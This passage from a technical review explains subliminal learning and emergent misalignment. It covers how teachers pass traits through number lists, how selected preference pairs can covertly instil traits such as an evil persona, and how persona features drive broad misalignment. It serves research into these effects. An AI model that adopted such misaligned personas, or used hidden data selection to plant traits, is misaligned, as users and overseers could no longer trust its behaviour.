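Schrodi and colleagues look for the signal in positions rather than in particular numbers. At each position in a list from the cat teacher, they check what teachers with other favourite animals would predict next, given the same preceding text. A divergence token is one where the teachers' predictions differ. These tokens make up about 5% to 18% of the data.

Suppose that at some point in a list, the cat teacher gives 7 a probability of 0.42 and 3 a probability of 0.40, while the dog teacher has these the other way round. Greedy decoding has no sampling noise, so the cat teacher always writes 7 and the dog teacher always writes 3. A difference of only 0.02 in probability is enough to change the text. Where both teachers give 7 a probability of 0.9, both write 7, so that number doesn't help identify which teacher wrote it.

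Schrodi and colleagues tested whether divergence tokens matter by leaving some tokens out of the student's loss while keeping them in the text it read. Students trained only on divergence tokens still acquired the trait, while students trained only on the other tokens acquired little or none of it, even though those tokens made up at least 82% of the data. Divergence tokens also affected the transfer of misaligned tendencies.

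The experiment gives convincing evidence of where the signal is, but it does not explain why learning a few digits should make a student prefer cats. The linear and single-direction accounts would both predict the result, because the student can learn about the teacher's trait only where it changes the text.

Entanglement may then help determine which traits the signal transfers. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) describes students that acquire a teacher's bias toward certain answer letters. In Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out the divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its original size, a remainder within the noise, and the geometry of the output vectors predicted which letter biases transferred most strongly.

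### When the data carry the trait but the student does not learn it

A prompted teacher's lists contain more information about its prompt than a reader would suspect. Hu and colleagues show that, with unlimited unfiltered samples, the system prompt that produced the lists would fit them better than any other, because every other prompt would leave a positive Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The researchers then searched for the prompt by adjusting a string of vectors in its place and asking the model to put the result into words. In 18 of 20 attempts with Qwen, the recovered prompt named the right animal. The method also recovered the animal from lists written by Llama models, even though Llama students trained on those lists barely changed. So a signal in the data is not enough for transfer, because the student's training must also turn it into the trait.

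Schrodi and colleagues found that training a single early layer was enough to transfer the trait. Nief and colleagues also traced the effect to early layers, at tokens that appear in both training and testing, such as "Qwen" in the default system prompt. Switching on the LoRA weights only at those tokens recovered most of the effect, while switching them on at all other tokens produced very little. In one experiment, a student named the wolf in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% without it, compared with 9% for the original model.

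The student may therefore attach what it learns to the words shared by every training example, which would then act much like a new system prompt. Hu and colleagues tested this by training only the tokens' input vectors, and separately by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt. Both changes strengthened transfer and produced it in the Llama students that had not shown it before.

The signal is also fragile. In Schrodi and colleagues' experiments, rewording the prompts mostly suppressed transfer, even when the teacher with the trait did the rewording. Mixing lists from a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher with the same favourite animal had the same effect. A likely reason is that a digit reflects the teacher's preference only in its original context, since the same teacher might have chosen another digit after a different request.

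### Log-linearity: prompts and responses as vectors

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, set out a more general theory, which applies even if no teacher wrote the data. Let $p$ now stand for a user's prompt, $r$ for a response and $s$ for a system prompt. The theory assumes that there are vectors $\phi(s)$ and $\psi(p,r)$ such that

$$\log \Pr(r \mid p,s) \approx \langle \phi(s),\, \psi(p,r)\rangle$$

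where the angle brackets denote an inner product. This property is log-linearity. Imagine a table of log-probabilities with one row for each system prompt and one column for each pair of prompt and response. Log-linearity means that the table has low rank, so that a limited number of underlying columns can approximate all the others.

This property follows from the output layer for single tokens, but a transformer need not have it for whole responses. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* that it holds approximately in a wide range of models. Shetty (2026) reports in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* that about 10,000 dimensions capture most of the structure, which is absent before training and emerges early in pretraining.

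Write $\varnothing$ for an empty system prompt and $v_s = \phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)$ for the change that a prompt such as "You really love owls" makes. Subtracting the two log-probabilities gives

$$\log \Pr(r \mid p,s) - \log \Pr(r \mid p,\varnothing) \approx \langle v_s,\, \psi(p,r)\rangle$$

The inner product is positive for any response that the owl prompt makes more likely, even one that doesn't mention owls. The left-hand side is positive on average for lists sampled from the owl teacher, because that average is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

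A further assumption connects this to training, and Syla and Li (2026) state it explicitly in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their lecture notes on the theory. They assume that fine-tuning leaves the vectors $\psi$ almost unchanged and mainly moves the model's default vector $\phi(\varnothing)$. The movement depends on the sum of the $\psi$ vectors in the training data. If that sum points partly along $v_s$, the student should come to behave as if it had the owl prompt.

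### How ordinary preference data can instil a trait

Preference data pairs a chosen response $r^+$ with a rejected response $r^-$ to the same prompt. Training on it makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The relevant vector is therefore $\psi(p,r^+)-\psi(p,r^-)$, and its inner product with $v_s$ gives the score for logit-linear selection:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta(s) ={}& \left[\log \Pr(r^+\mid p,s)-\log \Pr(r^-\mid p,s)\right] \\
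&-\left[\log \Pr(r^+\mid p,\varnothing)-\log \Pr(r^-\mid p,\varnothing)\right] \\
\approx{}& \langle v_s,\,\psi(p,r^+)-\psi(p,r^-)\rangle
\end{aligned}$$

The score measures how much the system prompt strengthens the model's preference for the chosen response. Here are made-up log-probabilities for two pairs of answers about household budgets:

| Pair and system prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
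|---|---|---|---|
| A, no prompt | −40.0 | −42.0 | 2.0 |
| A, owl prompt | −40.5 | −42.8 | 2.3 |
| B, no prompt | −30.0 | −31.0 | 1.0 |
| B, owl prompt | −30.2 | −31.0 | 0.8 |

Pair A scores 0.3 and pair B scores −0.2. The owl prompt makes both answers in pair A less likely, but it lowers the probability of the rejected answer more. Someone reading the two answers would have no reason to think of owls.

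Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with a difference vector of length 1. Half have a component of 0.1 along the owl direction and half have −0.1. Over the whole dataset these components cancel. If we keep only the 500 pairs with positive scores, their components add up to 50. If the rest of each vector points in a random direction, those parts largely cancel and leave a total length of about 22. The cosine with the owl direction is 0.1 for each pair but about 0.91 for their sum.

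In real data, the remaining parts are not random, so the selected answers might all be shorter or more cheerful than the rejected ones, and the student would learn that difference too. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to work better on preference data than on ordinary fine-tuning examples, which are often less diverse and already push the model toward some other behaviour.

Aden-Ali and colleagues used selected pairs to train models to prefer particular animals, answer in a language absent from the data, or adopt the persona of an evil ruler. Hu and colleagues reproduced the method for flattery and misalignment, and the effects appeared even in students unrelated to the model that scored the pairs. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, found that methods based on subliminal learning, including this one, work better for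 preferences than for open-ended behaviours.

These successes support the idea that training a model on responses that a prompt favours has a similar effect to giving it the prompt. They are weaker evidence about low rank, because researchers can compute the score without knowing $\phi$, $\psi$ or the number of dimensions. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of reading-group slides, leaves open whether low rank explains the results.

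The theory also predicts the direction of the shift in emergent misalignment, which the one-step theorem could not. If a prompt describing a malicious assistant makes insecure code more likely, training on that code should make the model more malicious. When the user asks for insecure code for a security course, an ordinary assistant would write it anyway, so the malicious prompt should raise the code's probability less. That would fit the weaker effect of the educational data in GPT-4o, though it would not explain Nadaf's contrary result in a smaller model.

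### Linear in the outputs, linear in the weights

The linearized model approximates how outputs respond to a small change in the weights, whereas log-linearity approximates how they respond to a change of system prompt, which can be large, while the weights stay fixed. We can draw conclusions about training from log-linearity only with the added assumption about $\phi(\varnothing)$.

| Observation | Linearity in the weights | Linearity in the outputs |
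|---|---|---|
| A digit classifier learns from its teacher's responses to noise | Explains it | Does not apply, as the network has no system prompts or pretraining |
| A prompted teacher passes on its trait | Explains it only if some weight change would act like the prompt | Explains it if fine-tuning acts like a prompt |
| Selected preference pairs instil a trait | Allows it, but gives no sign without the gradients | Predicts it from the score |
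| Selected pairs affect unrelated models | Gives no reason to expect it | Explains it if the models have similar $\psi$ vectors |
| Number lists seldom affect unrelated models | Fits the need for a shared start | Does not explain it if the models have similar $\psi$ vectors |

Both can hold at once. If training moved only $\phi(\varnothing)$, the gradient of a response's log-probability would be $\psi(p,r)$, and the tangent kernel between two examples would be

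$$K\big((p,r),(p',r')\big) = \langle \psi(p,r),\,\psi(p',r')\rangle$$

The log-linear theory would then be a linearized model with $\phi(\varnothing)$ as its only parameter. A prompted teacher would differ from the student by $D = v_s$, as it differed by a steering vector in the single-direction account. The one-step theorem would apply.

In real training, however, the kernel depends on which weights can change, while the inner products of the $\psi$ vectors are the same whichever weights those are. Log-linearity therefore cannot explain why Feng and colleagues' student models named the cat far more often after training with a rank-1 LoRA than after full fine-tuning on the same lists.

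## The persona account: narrow data changes what kind of speaker the model imitates

The log-linear theory predicts that a model trained on responses favoured by some system prompt will behave as if it had that prompt. The persona account similarly predicts that fine-tuning shifts the model toward the kinds of character who would have written the training examples. Since a character has many traits, training that brings out one of them, such as a willingness to sabotage code, brings out others too.

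### Training examples as evidence about the speaker

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the strongest version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to continue a huge variety of documents. To do this well, it has to represent the beliefs, aims and manner of whoever is speaking. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. To predict the effect of training on an example with request $x$ and answer $y$, Marks and colleagues ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" The training should make the Assistant more like that character.

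This amounts to updating a probability for each character $c$ in the light of the training data $D$:

$$P(c \mid D) \propto P(c)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

Suppose the probability that the model is imitating a malicious character starts at 0.1%, and that such a character is ten times as likely as a helpful one to supply code with a hidden flaw. After three examples of such code, the probability rises to about 50%, and after six it is 99.9%. As in the log-linear theory, flawed code requested for a security course has little effect, because either character would supply it. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain inoculation prompting, in which developers reduce the spread of a bad behaviour by explicitly requesting it in the training prompts.

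However, a character who is helpful except when writing code would fit the data just as well as a malicious one, so which of them the model imitates depends on how probable each was before training on that data. The persona account therefore has to assume that the model starts with a low probability for characters who sabotage only code, presumably because they are rare in its pretraining text.

Gradient descent doesn't calculate these probabilities, but it can push a model in the same direction. Suppose a model's output is a weighted mixture of characters, with weights $w_c$ that come from adjustable scores $a_c$ through a softmax. Then

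$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c w_c\,p_c(y\mid x), \qquad \frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial a_c} = P(c\mid x,y) - w_c$$

The push on each character's score equals the amount by which the example raises that character's probability. The tangent kernel between two examples is the inner product of their lists of pushes, so it is positive if both examples favour the same characters. In this simple model, insecure code and an answer that recommends violence have a positive kernel if malicious characters are more likely than others to produce each of them. Like the log-linear theory, this model gives the direction of the change. A real model contains no such list of scores, so the case for the persona account depends on experiments.

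### Old bird names and former German cities

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training on harmless data can change a model's behaviour broadly, an effect they call weird generalization. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the experiments, in which each training example asks for a species of bird and the answer is one of 208 outdated names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). After this training, GPT-4.1 adopted a broad 19th-century persona, and Marks and colleagues mention that it said there were 38 US states. The effect was much weaker in models with freely available weights.

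In another experiment, the model learned to name a city when asked for a place related to a number, such as Danzig for 91. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a replication on Qwen3-14B. The data contained no nationalist text, but the fine-tuned model expressed German nationalism unprompted and brought up imperial and Nazi-era history.

These results are good evidence for the persona account because damage to a model's safety training would not explain them. A speaker who uses the bird names of 1838 probably lives in the 19th century, which affects what they would say about many other subjects. The bird names come from a book, so the model also cannot have picked up the persona from another model's hidden preferences.

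Such results are easier to explain afterward than to predict. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 datasets. The researchers were right 63% of the time and a leading language model 86%, where guessing would give 50%. The test was hard because many of the datasets came from a search for surprising effects. Still, people cannot reliably tell from reading the data which character a model will adopt.

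### Persona vectors and persona features

If fine-tuning changes the model's character, there should be a matching change in its activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for it with persona vectors, using a method that Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. One system prompt tells the model to be evil, for example, and another tells it to be harmless. A judge model discards answers that do not show the intended character or are incoherent. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations over the remaining answers of each kind:

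$$v = \bar h_{\text{evil}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding $v$ to the residual stream makes the model's answers more evil. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), who criticise the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, the main result is that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along persona vectors, and that these shifts can account for emergent misalignment.

This method requires researchers to choose the trait in advance. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched without choosing a trait first. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few features from a large set. Each feature is a direction in the model's activations. They trained the autoencoder on activations recorded while GPT-4o processed pretraining text, and obtained 2.1 million features.

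They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. On 44 test questions, they compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning, then steered the model with the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they named the toxic persona feature, was most active on pretraining passages that quote morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Among the models they examined, the increase in this feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

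Several of the other strong features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. These features suggest that the data need not point to a single evil character, since a sarcastic speaker might also give deliberately wrong advice. Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning strengthens any persona that makes the bad answers more likely, and that the model then takes on the persona's other habits too.

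"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" also tested whether the bad answers could be passing on the persona of the model that wrote them, as in subliminal learning. It trained o3-mini with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader rewards the bad ones. The grader returned only a score, so o3-mini had no examples from another model to copy. Misalignment still spread, which shows that copying another model's style is not necessary for the effect. Some of the resulting models referred to a different persona in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy" one.

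### Training a model to misbehave on only one topic

None of this explains why the model doesn't learn to give bad answers only on the training topic. To investigate this, Soligo and colleagues forced a model to learn the narrow behaviour and compared that with the general one. An earlier post by Soligo and Turner, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, gives the details.

A model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Adding good advice on other topics did not separate the two behaviours. General misalignment still appeared when a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. It disappeared only when that share fell to a twelfth, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

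What worked was a direct penalty on changes elsewhere. GPT-4o rewrote the medical examples as closely matching examples on other topics, such as finance. During training, the model had to fit the bad medical advice while keeping its probabilities on these other examples close to those of the original chat model:

$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{other topics}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Some models trained with a weaker penalty also seemed to have no general misalignment, but it emerged when the researchers scaled up the trained weights. The penalty had only hidden the general change in these models, so Soligo and Turner used models that showed no general misalignment even after this scaling.

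They trained general and narrow versions of three kinds of addition to the model: a single steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA. They compared the versions in three ways.

- **Efficiency.** They rescaled each trained addition to different lengths and measured its loss on the medical data. The general versions reached a lower loss, typically at a shorter length. Even at its best length, a narrow version fitted the medical data less well than the corresponding general one.
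- **Stability.** They replaced the trained weights $x$ with $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$, where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow version.
- **Training without the penalty.** They took the narrow versions, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. Both the steering vectors and the LoRA versions reverted to general misalignment.

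Oddly, a generally misaligned model is better at the medical task itself. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model has to check internally whether a question is medical, and that this check sometimes fails. Suppose the narrow model gives the target token a probability of 0.9 in 95% of cases but only 0.001 in the other 5%. Its average loss is about 0.45. A general model that always gives the token 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, although its average probability is lower. A reader objected that models should have no trouble recognising medical questions, and Soligo and Turner had not yet tested the suggested explanation.

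### Why the general solution costs less

The linear account can explain most of these results without such failures. Suppose every input's gradient has a component of 3 along a general direction, and medical inputs' gradients also have a component of 1 along a medical direction. Training must raise the model's tendency to give bad advice on medical questions by 1.

| Solution | Weight change (general, medical) | Length | Rise on medical questions | Rise on other questions |
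|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Training with a strong penalty | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Gradient descent on the medical data moves along its gradient, (3, 1), and so reaches the shortest weight change that fits. Most of that change is along the general direction, where each unit of movement has three times the effect. The narrow solution can use only the medical direction, so it has to be about three times as long. Learning it is also ten times slower, because the error falls at a rate proportional to 1² along the medical direction alone, compared with 3² + 1², or 10, in ordinary training.

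The same geometry explains the stability result. If we add noise of the same length with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the narrow solution gains or loses 0.1 along the general direction, which changes its medical output by 0.3. The solution from ordinary training lies along the medical gradient, so noise at right angles to it has no first-order effect on the medical output. Efficiency and stability both follow from the difference in gradient strength, so they aren't independent evidence for a special kind of general solution.

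The reversion is harder to explain. The narrow solution's loss was still above that of the general solution, so further training could reduce it. If the narrow solution had fitted the data perfectly, its gradient would have been zero and the weights would not have moved. Suppose further training raises the medical output by another 1. The weights move from (0, 1) to (0.3, 1.1), and the output on other questions rises by 0.9. General misalignment returns, as in the experiment, but the medical component remains. A complete return to the ordinary solution would require something that shrinks this component, such as weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero.

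Clarke and colleagues make a similar argument about a regression model with a penalty on large coefficients. A feature with larger values needs a smaller coefficient to produce the same output, so the penalty favours that feature.

The earlier calculation with weak overlaps also implies that the effects of training on very few examples should spread less. Soligo and Turner produced narrow misalignment by training repeatedly on about 4 examples with a rank-1 LoRA, or 15 to 25 with rank 32. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

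Separate evidence suggests that training uses a shared direction. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured how narrow fine-tuning changed activations on unrelated web text. The average change revealed the training topic, and adding it to the model's activations produced text similar to the training data. In models trained on false facts, removing this change raised the loss on the training data. In two of three models, removing it also lowered the loss on ordinary text, so in those models the shared change helped with the narrow task but did some harm elsewhere. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the change considerably.

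### What pretraining has to supply

The linear account takes the gradients at the start of fine-tuning as given. It can explain why a model uses a strong general direction, but not why that direction exists or why it connects bad medical advice with violence instead of, say, bad spelling. The persona account suggests that the direction represents an author's character. Character affects everything an author writes, so a model that represents it in one place can use it to predict text on any subject.

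Two findings fit this explanation. Soligo and colleagues report that, at equal length, the general solution changes the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one does, which suggests that the general direction also matters for ordinary prediction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from successive published checkpoints of OLMo-3 and found that the vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their final versions, but they could still steer the finished chat model. Nadaf likewise argues that emergent misalignment uses a persona subspace that existed before fine-tuning.

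The vectors' early appearance doesn't show what caused them to form. One test would be to pretrain models on text in which an author's conduct on one subject doesn't predict their conduct on others, and see whether narrow training still changes behaviour broadly. In a 2025 talk, Soligo and colleagues acknowledged that they had done no pretraining experiments, and that their measures of efficiency and stability had little theoretical basis and had not yet predicted a new result.

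### Does the whole character change?

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data, not the model adopting an evil persona. They tested whether its spread depends on distance from the training data. For each of 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, they recorded the original model's activations and measured their cosine distance from the average activations for the training prompts. Then they fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil its answers were from 0 to 100.

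The fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to questions closer to their training data. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and how evil the answers were was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The relationship is probably weaker for individual questions, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer for each model. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, closer questions were also more open-ended, which may make evil answers easier to give.

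When a system prompt told the original models to be evil, the average correlation with distance was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same unfiltered questions. The correlations for the prompted models varied widely, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. The result is strong evidence against a complete switch of character that applies equally to all inputs, but weaker evidence against a persona that becomes more active on some inputs than on others. We would expect this variation if fine-tuning strengthened a persona feature by an amount that depended on the input, and a kernel that declines with distance would give the same pattern.

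The format of the data matters as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as coding tasks and insecure code as advice. The code format produced less misalignment in every case, by an average of 52.5%. A persona account is compatible with this, since a strange string in a program may be weaker evidence about its author than the same words spoken to a patient. But the account did not predict the size of the effect.

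Researchers also disagree about whether different datasets cause the same internal change. Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models and found cosine similarities above 0.8 between these directions. Li and colleagues found a similar value, 0.77, between Olmo models trained on medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code models. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised them to 15.3%. A single direction for evil therefore does not explain emergent misalignment in general, though different datasets might still bring out different bad characters.

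Domingues and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by measuring behaviour. Their benchmark, EMERGE, scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and excludes questions on the training topic. They tested 8 models on 13 datasets and, for most datasets, also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. They reported the increase in each behaviour as a share of the largest possible increase.

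Models with the same score on Betley and colleagues' eight questions often misbehaved in different ways. In 68% of such pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. On average, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions, yet their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Wang and colleagues also found that each dataset produced a different mixture of misbehaviour. If a persona account needs a different mixture of characters for each dataset, it becomes hard to refute unless we can use it to predict the mixture before training.

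A fine-tuned model may also give bad answers because it has become less capable, but lost capability cannot explain the overall pattern. Domingues and colleagues tested knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and flagged any model that lost more than five percentage points. Ministral-3-14B had the largest rise in misbehaviour, 0.57, and lost 6.7 points, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. But Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much and had a rise of only 0.22, while Llama-3.3-70B lost just 1.7 points and had a rise of 0.31.

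Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, with an average rise of 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its architecture is the reason, because their LoRA modified the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. If they are right, a model that has learned the relevant characters may still change little when training cannot modify the weights needed to express them.

How easily emergent misalignment can be reversed may also depend on incidental features of the data. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that 120 examples of secure code were enough to return a misaligned GPT-4o to 0% misaligned answers, which looks like a quick return to the old character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes similarly rapid recoveries in other models, but traces them largely to a difference in length between the good and bad training answers. After evening out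 the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly switch the models between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

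## Must teacher and student start from the same weights?

Researchers disagree about how closely the student must be related to the teacher for subliminal learning to occur. The one-step theorem assumes that both models start from the same weights, and the first experiments suggested that transfer requires this. In a 2025 summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Cloud and colleagues wrote that the effect "only occurs when the teacher and student share the same base model". Blank and colleagues suggest this is because transfer relies partly on how a steering vector happens to shift the digits in one specific model. Several groups have since found transfer between models that started from different weights, though it is usually much weaker with number lists.

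### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's guarantee applies when teacher and student start from the same weights. The proof doesn't guarantee transfer between other pairs of models, but it doesn't rule it out.

In the earlier example with animals and numbers, the student's answer about animals moved by 0.1 × 0.1 because the same kernel applied once in the teacher and once in the student. If the models start from different weights, the first factor comes from the teacher's kernel and the second from the student's. A student kernel of 0.08 still moves the answer toward the teacher, by 0.008, while one of −0.08 moves it away by the same amount. Transfer can therefore occur between any two models whose kernels tend to agree in sign, and models that learned from similar text might well have such kernels.

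Even the guarantee does not require identical weights. If we reorder a student's hidden units, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the student's weights no longer match the teacher's entry by entry. But the network still computes the same function and has the same tangent kernel, so gradient descent changes its outputs exactly as before. The linear account requires that training on one input change the output on another in the same way for both models, and identical weights are just the simplest way to ensure this.

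Unrelated models also differ in many ordinary habits, and a student that imitates an unrelated teacher learns those too. To isolate the trait, researchers need a control student trained on outputs that the same teacher produced before acquiring the trait.

### Digit classifiers with different hidden layers

Brockers and colleagues used the digit classifier to find out which weights the teacher and student have to share. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units, followed by separate layers for the auxiliary outputs and the class outputs. They gave some of the student's layers new random weights before training it on noise.

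| Student layers with new random weights | Effect on transfer |
|---|---|
| First hidden layer, second hidden layer, or both | Weaker, but it returns with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary layer | Much weaker |
| Class layer | Accuracy stays at the level of guessing |

They then changed the student's architecture and gave it the same starting weights as the teacher only in the two output layers. Students with one hidden layer fewer or one more still learned to classify digits better than chance, as did a convolutional network with a similar number of weights. Their accuracy was much lower than when student and teacher shared all their starting weights.

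A student with a random class layer fails because its training doesn't change that layer. The layer's ten rows are equally likely to be in any order, so for any image, the correct digit has a one in ten chance of getting the highest output. Average accuracy is therefore 10%, however much the hidden layers have learned.

An individual student can still score above chance by luck. In an idealized case where the hidden layers separate the digits perfectly, a random class layer assigns the ten labels to the ten groups at random. About a quarter of such assignments get two or more digits right, which gives an accuracy of at least 20%.

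This accounts for the result of Li and colleagues, whose students scored 9.5% when they started from different weights than the teacher. Their teacher and student differed in every layer, including the class layer, and a mismatch in the class layer alone brings average accuracy down to 10%. The score therefore can't show whether the hidden layers learned anything from the teacher. According to Brockers and colleagues' theory, the hidden layers learned nothing useful, because the auxiliary layers differed too. One could test this directly by fitting a new class layer to the trained student's hidden values and checking whether it works better than one fitted to an untrained network.

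### Why random sums can be enough

Each auxiliary output is a randomly weighted sum of the 256 values in the last hidden layer. A student with different hidden layers can learn to produce the same sums without reproducing all 256 values. Matching the sums determines only the part of its hidden values that lies in the span of the auxiliary weights.

The teacher has learned to shift its hidden values along a direction $\hat\omega_c$ when it sees digit $c$, where $\hat\omega_c$ is the class layer's weight vector $\omega_c$ scaled to length 1. Let $P_A$ be the projection onto the span of the $m$ auxiliary weight vectors, and $d$ the number of hidden values. The share of the shift that reaches the student's class output is about

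$$\hat\omega_c^\top P_A\,\hat\omega_c \approx \frac{m}{d}$$

With 10 auxiliary outputs, about 4% of the signal reaches the class outputs, and with 50, about 20% does. Unrelated variation in the hidden values also reaches the class outputs and acts as noise. This explains why students with new hidden layers need more auxiliary outputs than students that share the teacher's starting weights.

The one-step theorem does not cover this kind of transfer. The student learns the teacher's whole function on noise from a few random sums, and must then generalize to digits. The kernel regression formula is a better guide because it uses only the teacher's outputs and the student's own kernel.

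According to the theory, a student can learn the teacher's hidden values if it shares either the teacher's initial hidden-layer weights or its auxiliary layer. To perform well, it needs both, and in every case it also needs a class layer that matches the teacher's. Sharing the initial hidden-layer weights can make up for a random auxiliary layer because the student's hidden values still resemble the teacher's, so training can move the auxiliary weights toward the teacher's.

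Brockers and colleagues also worked out how much error the auxiliary layer can tolerate. If they add random errors of standard deviation $\delta$ to the student's auxiliary weights, the cosine between the teacher's and student's weight changes falls on average by a factor of at least

$$\sqrt{1+r^2}, \qquad r = \delta\sqrt{3d}$$

for the usual starting weights. With 256 hidden values and an error of 0.01, the cosine keeps at most 96% of its original value. When the errors are as large as the weights themselves, about 0.036, it keeps at most 71%. The formula assumes small errors, and it matched the first hidden layer well, but alignment in the second layer fell faster than predicted.

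The theory also predicts several failures, which the experiments confirmed:

- **Width.** A student whose first hidden layer is too narrow cannot reproduce the teacher's sums. One that is too wide fits the noise images it has seen without generalizing to others.
- **Number of classes.** On a dataset that adds handwritten letters, the student's accuracy fell faster than the teacher's as the number of classes grew.
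- **Size of the last hidden layer.** With thousands of hidden values, transfer collapsed even though teacher and student shared every starting weight. Noise in the gradients had rotated the student's auxiliary layer away from the teacher's, and freezing that layer prevented much of the loss.

Brockers and colleagues suggest that in a language model's output layer, number tokens might act as auxiliary outputs and animal names as class outputs. They cite evidence that models in the same family arrange their token vectors similarly, but they did not test the suggestion.

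### Language models with partly shared histories

For a language model, "start" can mean the start of pretraining or the start of imitation training, which comes later. The theorem is about the weights at the start of imitation training. Two models that begin pretraining from the same random weights can have different weights by then if they are trained on their data in different orders.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used this difference to vary what the models had in common. They used versions of Pythia and OLMo, two openly released model families, that had not been trained for chat. The Pythia models had 160 or 410 million weights and the OLMo models about a billion. Some of the Pythia models described as having different random starting weights actually had the same ones, so Tang and colleagues retrained two models themselves.

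Tang and colleagues fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, then trained students on 10,000 number lists that the teacher generated. Control students trained on lists from the teacher's original version. They measured the probability that each student gave to the animal on sentences the student had not seen, and counted how many students gave it a higher probability than every control for the same pair of models.

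| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same random start, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
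| OLMo, different random start, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer remained after every change. Among Pythia pairs that differed in both random start and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, whereas chance would produce more than 586 such students only 5% of the time. So none of the properties in the table is necessary for transfer. But the right-hand column leaves out the students that failed, so typical transfer between different models is even smaller than the gains listed there. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between models also tended to need long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

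Starting imitation from identical weights still made by far the largest difference. Sharing only the random initialization raised the average gain for dogs by 6.8 percentage points in Pythia pairs with different data orders, but made no detectable difference in OLMo. This roughly fits the kernel view, since two models can have partly similar kernels without having the same weights, and the theorem doesn't determine how much similarity a shared random initialization leaves after pretraining.

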